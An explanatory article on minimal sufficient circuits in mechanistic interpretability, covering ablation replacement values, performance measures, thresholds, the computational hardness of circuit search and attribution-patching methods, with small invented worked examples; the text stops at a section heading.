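# Minimal sufficient circuits: using the smallest working part of a neural network to explain what it learned and when

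## What a minimal sufficient circuit is and why it is followed through training

A minimal sufficient circuit is the smallest part of a trained neural network that still does a given task when a researcher disables everything else. The idea is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. Most work in the field examines networks that have finished training. Some researchers instead extract a circuit at several points during training to find out when a method for doing the task was in place and what happened to it afterwards.

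A neural network is a large formula, and training adjusts the numbers in it, called weights. For each batch of examples with known answers, a program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts that weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this thousands or millions of times. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. A network can fit its training examples by storing the answers, so researchers test it on examples left out of training.

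Even a perfect score on unseen examples does not show which method a network uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that different weights can implement the same function, so two models with similar loss may differ substantially in effective complexity. The same is true of one network at two checkpoints during training.

### A network small enough to check by hand

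Take an invented network that adds two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 4. It has two intermediate nodes, *h1* and *h2*, and one output, which a final step rounds to the nearest whole number. Each node adds up what arrives along its incoming edges, and each edge multiplies what passes along it by a weight. (Nodes in real networks usually apply a non-linear step as well.) Suppose two checkpoints hold these weights:

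| Edge | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| *a* → *h1* | 1 | 1 |
| *b* → *h1* | 0 | 1 |
| *a* → *h2* | 0 | 0.3 |
| *b* → *h2* | 1 | −0.3 |
| *h1* → output | 1 | 1 |
| *h2* → output | 1 | 0.3 |

At the earlier checkpoint, *h1* holds *a*, *h2* holds *b*, and the output adds them. At the later checkpoint, *h1* already holds the sum, and *h2* adds an error of 0.09 × (*a* − *b*). The error is never larger than 0.36, so rounding removes it. Both checkpoints give the right answer for all 25 possible pairs, so their scores are identical.

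The drawing of nodes and edges is the network's computation graph. In a language model, the nodes may be single neurons, whole layers, or attention heads, which are the units that move information between positions in the text. A circuit is a subset of this graph proposed as the part that does the task. For the later checkpoint, the obvious circuit to propose is the three edges that run through *h1*.

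Researchers test a proposal by ablation, which means disabling a part by replacing its output with something uninformative. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value that the part takes on a corrupted input, which has the same form but a different correct answer. Suppose the later network receives 3 and 1, and someone ablates the edge from *a* to *h1*. Replacing the 3 with zero gives a rounded output of 1. Replacing it with the average value of *a*, which is 2, gives 3. Replacing it with 4, the value from the corrupted pair 4 and 3, gives 5. All three answers are wrong, but by different amounts, and using the average would have changed nothing on an input where *a* was 2. An ablation therefore needs to be tested on many inputs, and the choice of replacement can affect the conclusion.

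Sufficiency is how well the network still does the task when only the circuit works normally. Setting the three edges outside the proposed circuit to zero makes the output exactly *a* + *b*. Giving them values from corrupted inputs instead adds an error too small to change the rounded answer. The circuit scores 25 out of 25 either way.

To test whether the circuit is necessary, researchers instead disable it, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how much performance on the task drops. With the circuit disabled, the output here rounds to 0 for every input, which is correct only for 0 + 0.

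Sufficiency alone is too weak a requirement, because the whole network trivially meets it. The circuit must also be minimal, meaning that no part can be removed without making it fail. In the three-edge circuit, cutting either input edge stops one of the numbers from reaching the output, and cutting the output edge stops both. This graph is also small enough to see that no circuit with fewer edges would work, because both numbers have to reach the output. In a large network, a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere even when nothing more can be removed from the one that was found.

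The earlier checkpoint needs four edges, with one route for each number. Between the two checkpoints, the score stayed at 25 out of 25 while circuit size fell from four edges to three. Over the same period, *h2* went from carrying half of the computation to carrying a leftover part of it.

Whether a circuit is minimal and sufficient depends on the task. Barez and colleagues write that researchers usually define the capability of interest as a dataset of queries that exercise it, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The circuit and the model may disagree on other inputs. Given 9 and 0, the later network outputs 9.81, which rounds to 10, whereas its three-edge circuit gives 9. The circuit's answer happens to be correct, but the circuit fails to describe what the network does with large numbers.

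### Where the idea comes from

The word "circuit" in this sense comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and defined a circuit as a subgraph made of features and the weighted edges between them. They used "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activity, often a single neuron, that responds to some property of the input. In one of their examples, a neuron that detects curves receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights connecting them are arranged in the shape of a curve, so a reader can see from the weights that the neuron responds to a matching piece of curve at each point along the line. Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called deliberately speculative: that features are the fundamental units of networks, that such circuits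 exist, and that similar features and circuits form across different models.

Olah and colleagues mostly identified circuits by inspecting the weights. They argued that a claim about a circuit can be refuted, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. But they were explaining how one feature arises from others, not looking for the smallest set of parts that could perform a whole task.

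In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each, performs a narrow task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 nodes, each an attention head rather than a feature. They disabled everything outside the circuit by replacing its outputs with averages. They used averages rather than zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on an earlier part's usual output as if it were a constant.

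They then judged the circuit by three criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the whole model, so faithfulness here means sufficiency. (Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient.) A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. This can be checked by disabling the same parts in the circuit and in the full model and seeing whether the two still behave alike. A circuit is minimal if it has no irrelevant parts.

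To show why an explanation should be complete as well as faithful, Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical, separate circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. If one is disabled in the full model, the other still produces the answer, so neither is necessary on its own. They hold that a good explanation has to include both. Their minimality criterion allows this because it keeps any part whose removal does serious damage once some other set of parts is already gone. They therefore count the pair as minimal, although one circuit would suffice.

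A minimal *sufficient* circuit is only one working copy, so its size gives no information about spare copies. If a network lost its spare copy during training, the smallest sufficient circuit would stay the same size.

Both works are dated. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and programs now do much of the searching that Wang and colleagues did step by step. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test case, though, partly because its results can be compared with existing literature.

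### Regularization and grokking

Regularization pushes training towards small or few weights. In its simplest form, training minimises the loss plus a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, which in basic training procedures is equivalent to penalising the sum of the squared weights. Its effect weakens as a weight gets smaller, so weights shrink without quite reaching zero. An L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute values, which pushes equally hard on small and large weights and can bring them all the way to zero. In the invented network, the squared weights add up to 4 at the earlier checkpoint and 3.27 at the later one, and would add up to 3 if the leftover weights around *h2* reached zero, so the squared penalty favours the more compact method. But the penalty can also fall without removing any edges. Changing the two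 weights into *h1* from 1 to 0.84 and the weight out of it from 1 to 1.19 lowers the penalty, while the three-edge circuit still computes practically the same sum.

Grokking is when a network starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic operations, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network saw only part of each table. In some cases, accuracy on the visible entries became nearly perfect early on, while accuracy on the hidden ones stayed close to guessing for a very long stretch before climbing. Both scores are flat during that stretch, so finding out whether the network is changing requires looking inside it.

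Small arithmetic tasks are the classic setting for grokking, but it also occurs in others. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, reported it in models that are not neural networks, including linear regression. It is less certain how much we can learn about large language models from grokking. Barez and colleagues warn that grokking experiments differ from language-model training in the amount of data, the strength of weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the experiments' quantitative conclusions carry over directly.

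### What a series of circuits is meant to answer

Finding a minimal sufficient circuit at each of several checkpoints should show when the algorithm formed. If some small part of the network suffices for the task at one checkpoint, and no such part did at the checkpoint before, the algorithm formed between them. The score may not rise at the same time, because a working part can exist while other parts still outweigh its effect on the output. A claim about an algorithm also has to be tested on inputs the network has not seen, since a part that has merely stored the training answers will pass a test on the training examples. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) studies a similar question about concepts inside a language model, also by intervening at successive checkpoints.

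The series should also show which parts of the network carry out the method and whether those parts change during training. In the invented network, *h1* does the adding at the end of training. If a researcher tested the final circuit's three edges on the earlier weights, the output would be *a*, which is correct for only 5 of the 25 pairs. The network could already add with those earlier weights, but it used a different set of edges. A researcher who followed only the final edges would miss this, while one who searched again at each stage could find it.

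Training often continues long after the score has settled, and any regularization keeps acting on the weights. The circuit may stay as it is, shrink, or move to other parts of the network while the score stays flat.

Several researchers have recently argued for studying how a model trains, and not only the finished model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that most circuit analysis looks at a single model and often a single checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the circuit exists in a larger model, in a second training run with a different random start, or a few thousand steps earlier. They would rather ask why a model developed a behaviour than why it gave one particular output. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, also asks which rival circuits a surviving circuit competed with and replaced. Barez and colleagues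 argue that a capability can be stable while the components behind it change, so an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may not hold at another. Biderman and colleagues also consider the opposite view, that testing and after-the-fact repairs are enough as long as systems keep improving. They grant that this approach has worked, but argue that without a theory of training it cannot anticipate failures, and that success at one scale offers little guidance at the next.

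## Choosing the test a circuit must pass

The size of the smallest sufficient circuit depends on how researchers test for sufficiency. They have to decide what counts as one part, what to put in place of a disabled part, how to measure performance, and how much of that performance the circuit must keep. They also have to use the same test at every checkpoint, or a change in the test will look like a change in the network.

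Researchers have no standard way to test a circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. When Miller and colleagues retested that circuit using other methods that look just as reasonable, it scored above 100% or below 0%.

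### The unit

A circuit can be made of layers, attention heads, neurons, single weights or learned features. Large units keep the search manageable. Pythia-1b, from a family of language models with many published checkpoints, has 128 attention heads but about 131,000 neurons in its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each position in the text separately. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits at 154 checkpoints per model, so they used heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes. But a block counts as one node however little of it the task uses. If the working part shrank from thousands of neurons to a dozen inside the same block, circuit size would not change. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, counted individual neurons instead, which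 lets them detect such a change.

Single weights are finer still. When the nodes are neurons, each edge is one weight, as in the adding network of the previous section. Testing weights one by one suits small networks, but a language model has far too many.

Neurons pose a different problem because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features can be easier to interpret, but any errors in the second network carry over to the circuit, and following the circuit through training requires features that stay comparable between checkpoints. Yao and colleagues cite recent work by Arora and colleagues in which circuits of ordinary neurons were as sparse as circuits of features, which weakens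 the case for training a second network.

Researchers also have to choose between testing nodes and testing edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in a sequence. In one test they kept only the edges that the search had selected. In another they kept every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge, and accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher. Miller and colleagues found the opposite on indirect object identification, where keeping only the specified edges gave the higher score. The results are compatible because the two teams used different performance measures and extra edges can carry signals against the right answer as well as for it. Both results support Miller and colleagues' recommendation to test edges when a circuit is specified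 as edges, and to test at particular positions in the text when it is specified at those positions.

### The replacement value

Zero is the simplest replacement because it requires no other inputs. Wang and colleagues avoided it because later parts may rely on a part's usual output. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, points out that performance may therefore drop after zeroing either because the edge mattered or because the later parts received something unfamiliar. Zeroing can also make a circuit look better than it is. In tests on language models, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that one set of heads did very well when everything else was set to zero, although removing those heads did much less damage than removing a competing circuit. The high score may have come partly from silencing heads that interfere with the task.

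An average avoids some of this, because it keeps what is constant across inputs and removes what varies. But an average can be unfamiliar too. If a neuron outputs 0 for singular nouns and 10 for plural ones, its average of 5 may never occur. The result also depends on which inputs are averaged. When Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts, the score of the indirect object circuit rose steadily.

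The value from a corrupted input is always one that the part really produces. It preserves everything the two inputs share, but it also adds evidence for a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues show this effect on a task in which Pythia-2.8b must recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing the whole model's activity with averages left accuracy at about 33%, the same as guessing. Replacing it with values from corrupted prompts, which always named an athlete from a different sport, reduced accuracy to 0%.

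Which replacement is right depends on what the researcher counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known algorithm. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit therefore needs this edge if removed edges are set to zero, but not if they take their values from a corrupted input, which preserves the position information. Similarly, zeroing would require an indirect object circuit to include the parts that make the model predict a name at all, while averaging over similar sentences would require only the parts that choose which name.

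Later work has mostly confirmed that these choices matter. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a circuit that completes a date range with a later year. Changing only the replacement values, from averages to corrupted values, cut the circuit from 28 edges to 16. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs. Their reported overlap of 0.571 is 16/28, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. A change of that size between two checkpoints would look like substantial shrinkage.

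*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) qualifies the finding by showing that some methods are much less sensitive than others to what replaces an ablated head's output. It measures how well a ranking separates backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, from the rest. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Rankings based on ablating one head at a time scored from 0.603 when the replacement was zeros to 0.753 when it was averages. A ranking that accounts for other ablated heads scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements tested. However, this experiment was about finding backup heads, not scoring a circuit for sufficiency.

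No single replacement has become standard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros, then repeats the main tests with averages to check whether the results depend on the choice. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) favours averages because they gave much more complete circuits than corrupted values did. It acknowledges that its circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in any activity that should make no difference if the proposed explanation is correct. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how much its results depend on the replacement instead of assuming that one circuit will hold under all of them.

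### The performance measure

A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the right answer scores higher than the alternatives. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how much higher the right answer scores. A model that gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.2 is as accurate as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.01.

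The logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, does measure the margin. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it is about 1.1 for the first model and 4.5 for the second. Tigges and colleagues generally prefer it because it may be better at detecting parts that work against the right answer. But some tasks have several right answers. For example, any number from 33 to 99 correctly completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". For these tasks they use the probability difference, which is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

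Kullback–Leibler divergence compares all of the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's. For each possible output, it multiplies the full model's probability by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the circuit's, then adds up the results. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Bayat Makou and colleagues use it to decide which edges to remove. Senthil Kumar reports it alongside accuracy, because a circuit can pick the right answer without reproducing the rest of the model's behaviour. Because the divergence measures how closely the circuit matches the model, a circuit that corrects one of the model's mistakes gets a worse score. This makes it suitable for explaining the model, but less suitable for finding out when some part of the model first became able to do the task.

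Even with a measure chosen, a circuit's score depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 85%, while dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to about 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the score was substantially higher, and the scores on a few individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average, since a good average can hide prompts on which the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

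A score above 100% usually means that the circuit leaves out parts that lower the full model's score. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit of learned features in Pythia-70m had a logit difference 3.48 times the full model's. This circuit would pass any test that sets only a minimum score, although it describes the model poorly.

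Some researchers also subtract a baseline. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) subtracts the score of a fully ablated model from both the circuit's score and the intact model's score, then divides the first result by the second. This makes scores with different chance levels easier to compare, provided the baseline disables the same parts as the circuit test. In this paper, however, the baseline ablates every attention head and neuron, while the circuit test leaves the attention heads and the earlier layers working. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above zero.

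### Two meanings of "sufficient"

Yao and colleagues study subject–verb agreement with pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. The base sentence might begin "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and its partner "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". The agreement gap, *G*, is the average logarithm of the probability of the base sentence's verb divided by the probability of its partner's verb. For a model that has learned agreement, *G* is positive on base sentences and negative on their partners. The two formulas are:

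necessity = (*G*(base) − *G*(base, circuit averaged)) ÷ *G*(base)

sufficiency = (*G*(base) − *G*(base, circuit swapped)) ÷ (*G*(base) − *G*(partner))

"Averaged" means that the circuit's activity is set to its average over many sentences, and "swapped" means that it is set to its values on the partner sentence. In both cases, the rest of the model runs as usual on the base sentence.

Suppose *G* is 4 on the base sentences and −4 on their partners. A gap of 4 means the right verb is typically about 55 times as probable as the wrong one. If averaging the circuit lowers the gap on the base sentences to 1, necessity is (4 − 1) ÷ 4, or 75%. If swapping it lowers the gap to −1, sufficiency is (4 − (−1)) ÷ (4 − (−4)), or 62.5%.

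Yao and colleagues measure sufficiency by how far the circuit can push the model towards the other answer while the rest of the model keeps working. The usual test disables everything outside the circuit and checks whether the model can still do the task. We call Yao and colleagues' version swap sufficiency to distinguish it from the usual one.

The two can give completely different results. For example, suppose one node detects whether the subject is singular or plural, a second node passes this on to the output, and the proposed circuit is the first node alone. Swapping the first node's value changes what the second node passes on, and the gap goes from 4 to −4, so swap sufficiency is 100%. The usual test disables the second node, so nothing about the subject reaches the output, the gap is 0, and sufficiency is 0%. Miller and colleagues make the general point that inserting values into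 a circuit lets their effect travel through edges outside it, while ablating everything else confines the signal to the circuit.

A circuit can also pass the usual test and fail the swap test. Suppose three nodes each hold 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The output adds them up, limits the total to between −1 and 1, and multiplies it by 4. If the circuit is one of these nodes and the other two are set to their average of 0, a singular subject gives a total of 1. The gap is still 4, so the circuit scores 100% on the usual test. If only the circuit's node is swapped, the total is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the gap does not change and swap sufficiency is 0%. The choice of replacement matters here as well, because setting the other two nodes to their corrupted values gives a total of −1 and the circuit fails the usual test.

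Yao and colleagues chose the swap because it is hard to define everything outside a circuit, especially when the proposed circuit is a single component. A test that disables everything else also has to make exceptions for parts that support almost everything the model does. For example, Yao and colleagues found that disabling the first layer's MLP block at the subject caused general damage. But the first node in the chain above would also score 100% on necessity, so it would pass both of their tests despite being only half of a working mechanism. Their neuron counts, which cover only the subject's position, therefore measure how many neurons it takes to control the answer, not how many could produce it alone.

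### The threshold

Three of these studies draw the line in different places:

| Study | What it counts | Measure | A circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Edges between heads and MLP blocks | Logit or probability difference, with corrupted values outside the circuit | It reaches at least 80% of the full model's score |
| Yao and colleagues | Neurons at the subject's position | Agreement gap | Necessity and swap sufficiency are both at least 50% |
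| Senthil Kumar | Edges between heads and MLP blocks | Accuracy, with corrupted values outside the circuit | It is within 0.05 of the full graph's accuracy |

These percentages are not comparable. When the gaps on the two sentences of a pair are equal and opposite, a swap sufficiency of 50% means that the swap has brought the gap to zero on average, so the model favors neither verb. A necessity of 50% means that the gap has halved, so the model may still favor the right verb every time. A circuit with 80% of the full model's logit difference may have perfect accuracy, or it may fail on the inputs where the full model's margin was small.

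Senthil Kumar's method changes the model to concentrate the behaviour, then tests the circuit against the changed model. If the changes had lowered the full model's accuracy, the circuit would have had a lower target to meet. When Senthil Kumar used the original model's accuracy as the target instead, 91 of the 96 circuits still passed on held-back test data.

No threshold is the natural choice, so researchers should try several. Yao and colleagues repeated their count at 30% and 70%. Bayat Makou and colleagues remove an edge when doing so changes the output by less than a set amount. They found that raising or lowering that amount by one setting changed circuit size by a factor of about two to three.

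Researchers who follow a circuit through training must also choose between a relative and an absolute threshold. A relative threshold, such as 80% of the full model's score, rises as the model improves, while an absolute threshold, such as a logit difference of 1.6, stays fixed. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.2 to the logit difference early in training and 0.5 later, so that the full score rises from 2 to 5. The relative test requires eight neurons both times. The absolute test requires eight at first but only four later, so the circuit appears to halve in size even though all ten neurons still contribute equally.

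A relative threshold can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose five neurons each contribute 0.4 early on, and five more with the same contribution join them later. The full score doubles from 2 to 4, so the relative test requires eight neurons instead of four, while the absolute test still requires four. The relative count grows only because the whole model is stronger, since the original neurons do the same thing as before. An absolute threshold is better for finding out when some part of the network could first do the task to a given standard, while a relative one is better for finding out how widely the model's current ability is spread.

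Relative thresholds are unreliable when the model can barely do the task. If the full model's logit difference is 0.05, a circuit can reach 80% of it through a random fluctuation of 0.04. Yao and colleagues left early checkpoints out of their comparison of attention heads because dividing by a gap close to zero gives unstable results, and Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful. A fixed tolerance has the same weakness. If a model chooses between two verbs with 52% accuracy, a circuit needs only 47% to be within 0.05, which an empty circuit could achieve by guessing. One solution is to look for circuits and apply the relative threshold only from the checkpoint where the full model reaches an absolute standard.

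## Searching for the smallest circuit at one checkpoint

Many circuits in a network may pass the same sufficiency test, including the whole network. Finding the smallest of them is much harder than running the test. "Smallest" has a strict sense and several looser ones, and most search methods can guarantee only a looser one.

### What "smallest" can mean

Take an invented network that receives a number *x*, either 1 or −1, and has to produce an output with the same sign. The output adds up what four parts send it. *A* sends 2*x*. *B2* also sends 2*x*, but only if a fifth part, *B1*, passes *x* on to it, so *B1* and *B2* form a backup path. *P* always sends 3 and *N* always sends −3. A disabled part sends zero. All the circuits below are sufficient:

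| Circuit | What the output adds up | Strictest sense in which it is minimal |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 2*x* | Cardinally minimal |
| *B1*, *B2* | 2*x* | Subset-minimal |
| *A*, *P*, *N* | 2*x* + 3 − 3 | Locally minimal |
| *A*, *B2* | 2*x* + 0 | Quasi-minimal |

The terms "cardinally minimal" and "subset-minimal" come from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026). A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest parts of any sufficient circuit, while a subset-minimal circuit has no smaller sufficient circuit inside it. The backup path is subset-minimal because neither *B1* nor *B2* works alone, but it is not cardinally minimal because a different circuit suffices with only one part.

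A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single part makes it fail. Without *P*, the circuit of *A*, *P* and *N* outputs 2*x* − 3, which is always negative. Without *N* it outputs 2*x* + 3, which is always positive, and without *A* it outputs zero. Yet removing *P* and *N* together leaves *A*, which works. A quasi-minimal circuit needs at least one part whose removal makes it fail. In the last row, *A* is such a part, while *B2* can be removed without making the circuit fail.

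A locally minimal circuit can fail to be subset-minimal because adding a part can break a working circuit, as adding *P* to *A* does. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if this never happens. Under a monotonic test, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. If a smaller circuit inside it passed the test, adding back all but one of the missing parts would give a circuit that also passed. The remaining part could then be removed on its own, so the original circuit would not be locally minimal. Language models contain parts that work against the right answer, so researchers can't assume that their test is monotonic. If removed parts were replaced with their averages instead of zeros, *P* and *N* would still send 3 and −3, and no circuit would need to include them.

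### Why exact search is infeasible

A graph with *n* edges has 2^*n* subsets of edges. Twenty edges give about a million subsets, few enough to test one by one. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) searches a network with 18,240 edges, for which the number of subsets has 5,491 digits. Even if the smallest circuit were known to have exactly ten edges, there would be about 10^36 candidates. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of some circuits, but only after shrinking them to a handful of edges.

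Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, give strong reasons to think that no method can always find the smallest circuit quickly, even by skipping nearly all the candidates. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of neurons arranged in layers, and measured circuit size in neurons. Deciding whether some circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class widely believed to be harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out every input on which it might fail.

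Simplifying the problem helps only a little. The search remains hard even when the network is shallow. If NP-complete problems have no efficient solution, as is commonly believed, then no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit when its size doesn't matter.

These results are about the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes them easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept that possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also point out that the single-input version can be translated into a well-studied logic problem that already has good solvers.

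Quasi-minimal circuits, by contrast, are easy to find with a binary search. The search starts with a list of the parts in any order. The full list passes the test and the empty list fails, so at some point adding one part turns a failing circuit into a passing one. To find such a point, the search tests the first half of the list, then tries a shorter list if that passes or a longer one if it fails, halving the range each time. For 18,240 edges this takes about 15 tests. The resulting circuit may still contain thousands of useless edges, because the search shows only that the last edge added is needed.

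### Searches that come with a proof

Hadad and colleagues search for circuits in small image classifiers using a verifier, a program that can prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's for every input in a region around the examples. This is a stronger guarantee than comparing the outputs on a sample of inputs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, circuits found by sampling had 12.6 neurons on average, and about 19% of them matched the network throughout the region. Those found with the verifier had 15.8 neurons on average, and all of them matched. The average search took 612 seconds with the verifier and 0.31 seconds with sampling.

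The same approach can make the test monotonic. The circuit must then also match the network for every value that inputs from a region at least as large could produce in the disabled parts. If any mixture of those values is allowed, a passing circuit will still pass when a part is added, because the proof already covered every value that part can take. A single pass that tries to remove each part once then yields a subset-minimal circuit.

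To find the circuit with the fewest parts, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are sets of parts from which every sufficient circuit must keep at least one. Without *P* and *N*, the invented network fails when *A* and *B1* are both disabled, and also when *A* and *B2* are, so both pairs are blocking sets. The smallest set containing a part from each pair is *A* alone, which is the cardinally minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this method always works when the test is monotonic. Listing every blocking set is infeasible in a larger network, so they listed those with up to three parts, which gives a lower bound on circuit size. In some runs, the circuit from the simple removal pass matched this bound, which proves that no smaller one existed. They acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

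### Scoring the edges

For larger networks, researchers usually score every edge first, then use the scores to decide which edges to keep. The most direct score comes from activation patching, in which a researcher ablates one edge by replacing its value with the one from the corrupted input and records how much the loss changes. Each edge needs its own forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks.

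Edge attribution patching estimates all of these changes at once. Consider an edge from node *u* to node *v*. Let *z* be what *u* sends on the ordinary input and *z′* what it sends on the corrupted one. Ablating the edge changes the input to *v*, called *h*, by *z′* − *z*. For a small change, the effect on the loss *L* is roughly the size of the change times the slope:

*L*(*h* + *z′* − *z*) ≈ *L*(*h*) + (*z′* − *z*) × ∂*L*/∂*h*

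The attribution score is the last term, (*z′* − *z*) × ∂*L*/∂*h*. If a node sends a list of numbers, the change and the slope are both lists, and the score is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Between single neurons, the change is also multiplied by the weight of the edge. One forward pass on each input gives every *z* and *z′*. One backward pass, which training uses to calculate how the loss responds to each weight, gives every slope.

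The formula ignores how the slope changes between *z* and *z′*. Suppose *v* passes on its input up to a limit of 1. On the ordinary input it receives 3 from *u*, and on the corrupted input it receives 0. Ablating the edge would lower the output of *v* from 1 to 0. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the score is also zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to attribution patching.

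To deal with flat regions, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the integrated-gradients version of the method, which averages the slope over several points between the corrupted input and the ordinary one. In the example, five evenly spaced points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first and 0 at the others. The average is therefore 0.2, and the estimated change is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. Twenty points give an estimate of −0.9, closer to the true change of −1. In a language model, Hanna and colleagues blend the numerical codes of the two input texts and run the whole model on each blend.

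| Scoring method | Passes for each pair of inputs | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per edge | About 32,500 |
| Edge attribution patching | Two forward, one backward | 3 |
| Integrated-gradients version, five points | About five times as many as attribution patching | About 15 |

Averaging also allows Kullback–Leibler divergence to be used as the loss, because the slopes on blended inputs are generally not zero. On the ordinary input, the intact model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, so every slope and every plain attribution score is zero.

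Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that attribution patching recovered known circuits better on average than earlier automated methods. Hanna and colleagues object that a circuit can share most of its nodes with a known one and still fail at the task. They compared the scoring methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small by testing directly whether the circuits were sufficient. On subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching gave useless circuits until they were allowed 1,000 edges, partly because it underrated the edge from the input to the first MLP block. The integrated-gradients version did at least as well as the plain version on every task when both used the same measure. Its ranking of all the edges matched activation patching's less closely than the plain version's did, but it agreed better on the top few dozen edges,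 which matter most for a small circuit.

Exact scores don't guarantee the best circuit either. On indirect object identification, activation patching quickly produced circuits with more than 80% of the full model's performance, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% when they used the logit difference. But on a task that requires naming a word's category, the integrated-gradients version with Kullback–Leibler divergence eventually matched the full model's score, and activation patching did not. Activation patching measures each edge with all the others working, but a circuit has to work with most of them disabled.

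Researchers also have to combine scores from many inputs. He et al. average the scores and then take the absolute value, which keeps edges that consistently work against the right answer. But because the averaging comes first, an edge that raises the loss on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the rest scores zero.

### From scores to a circuit

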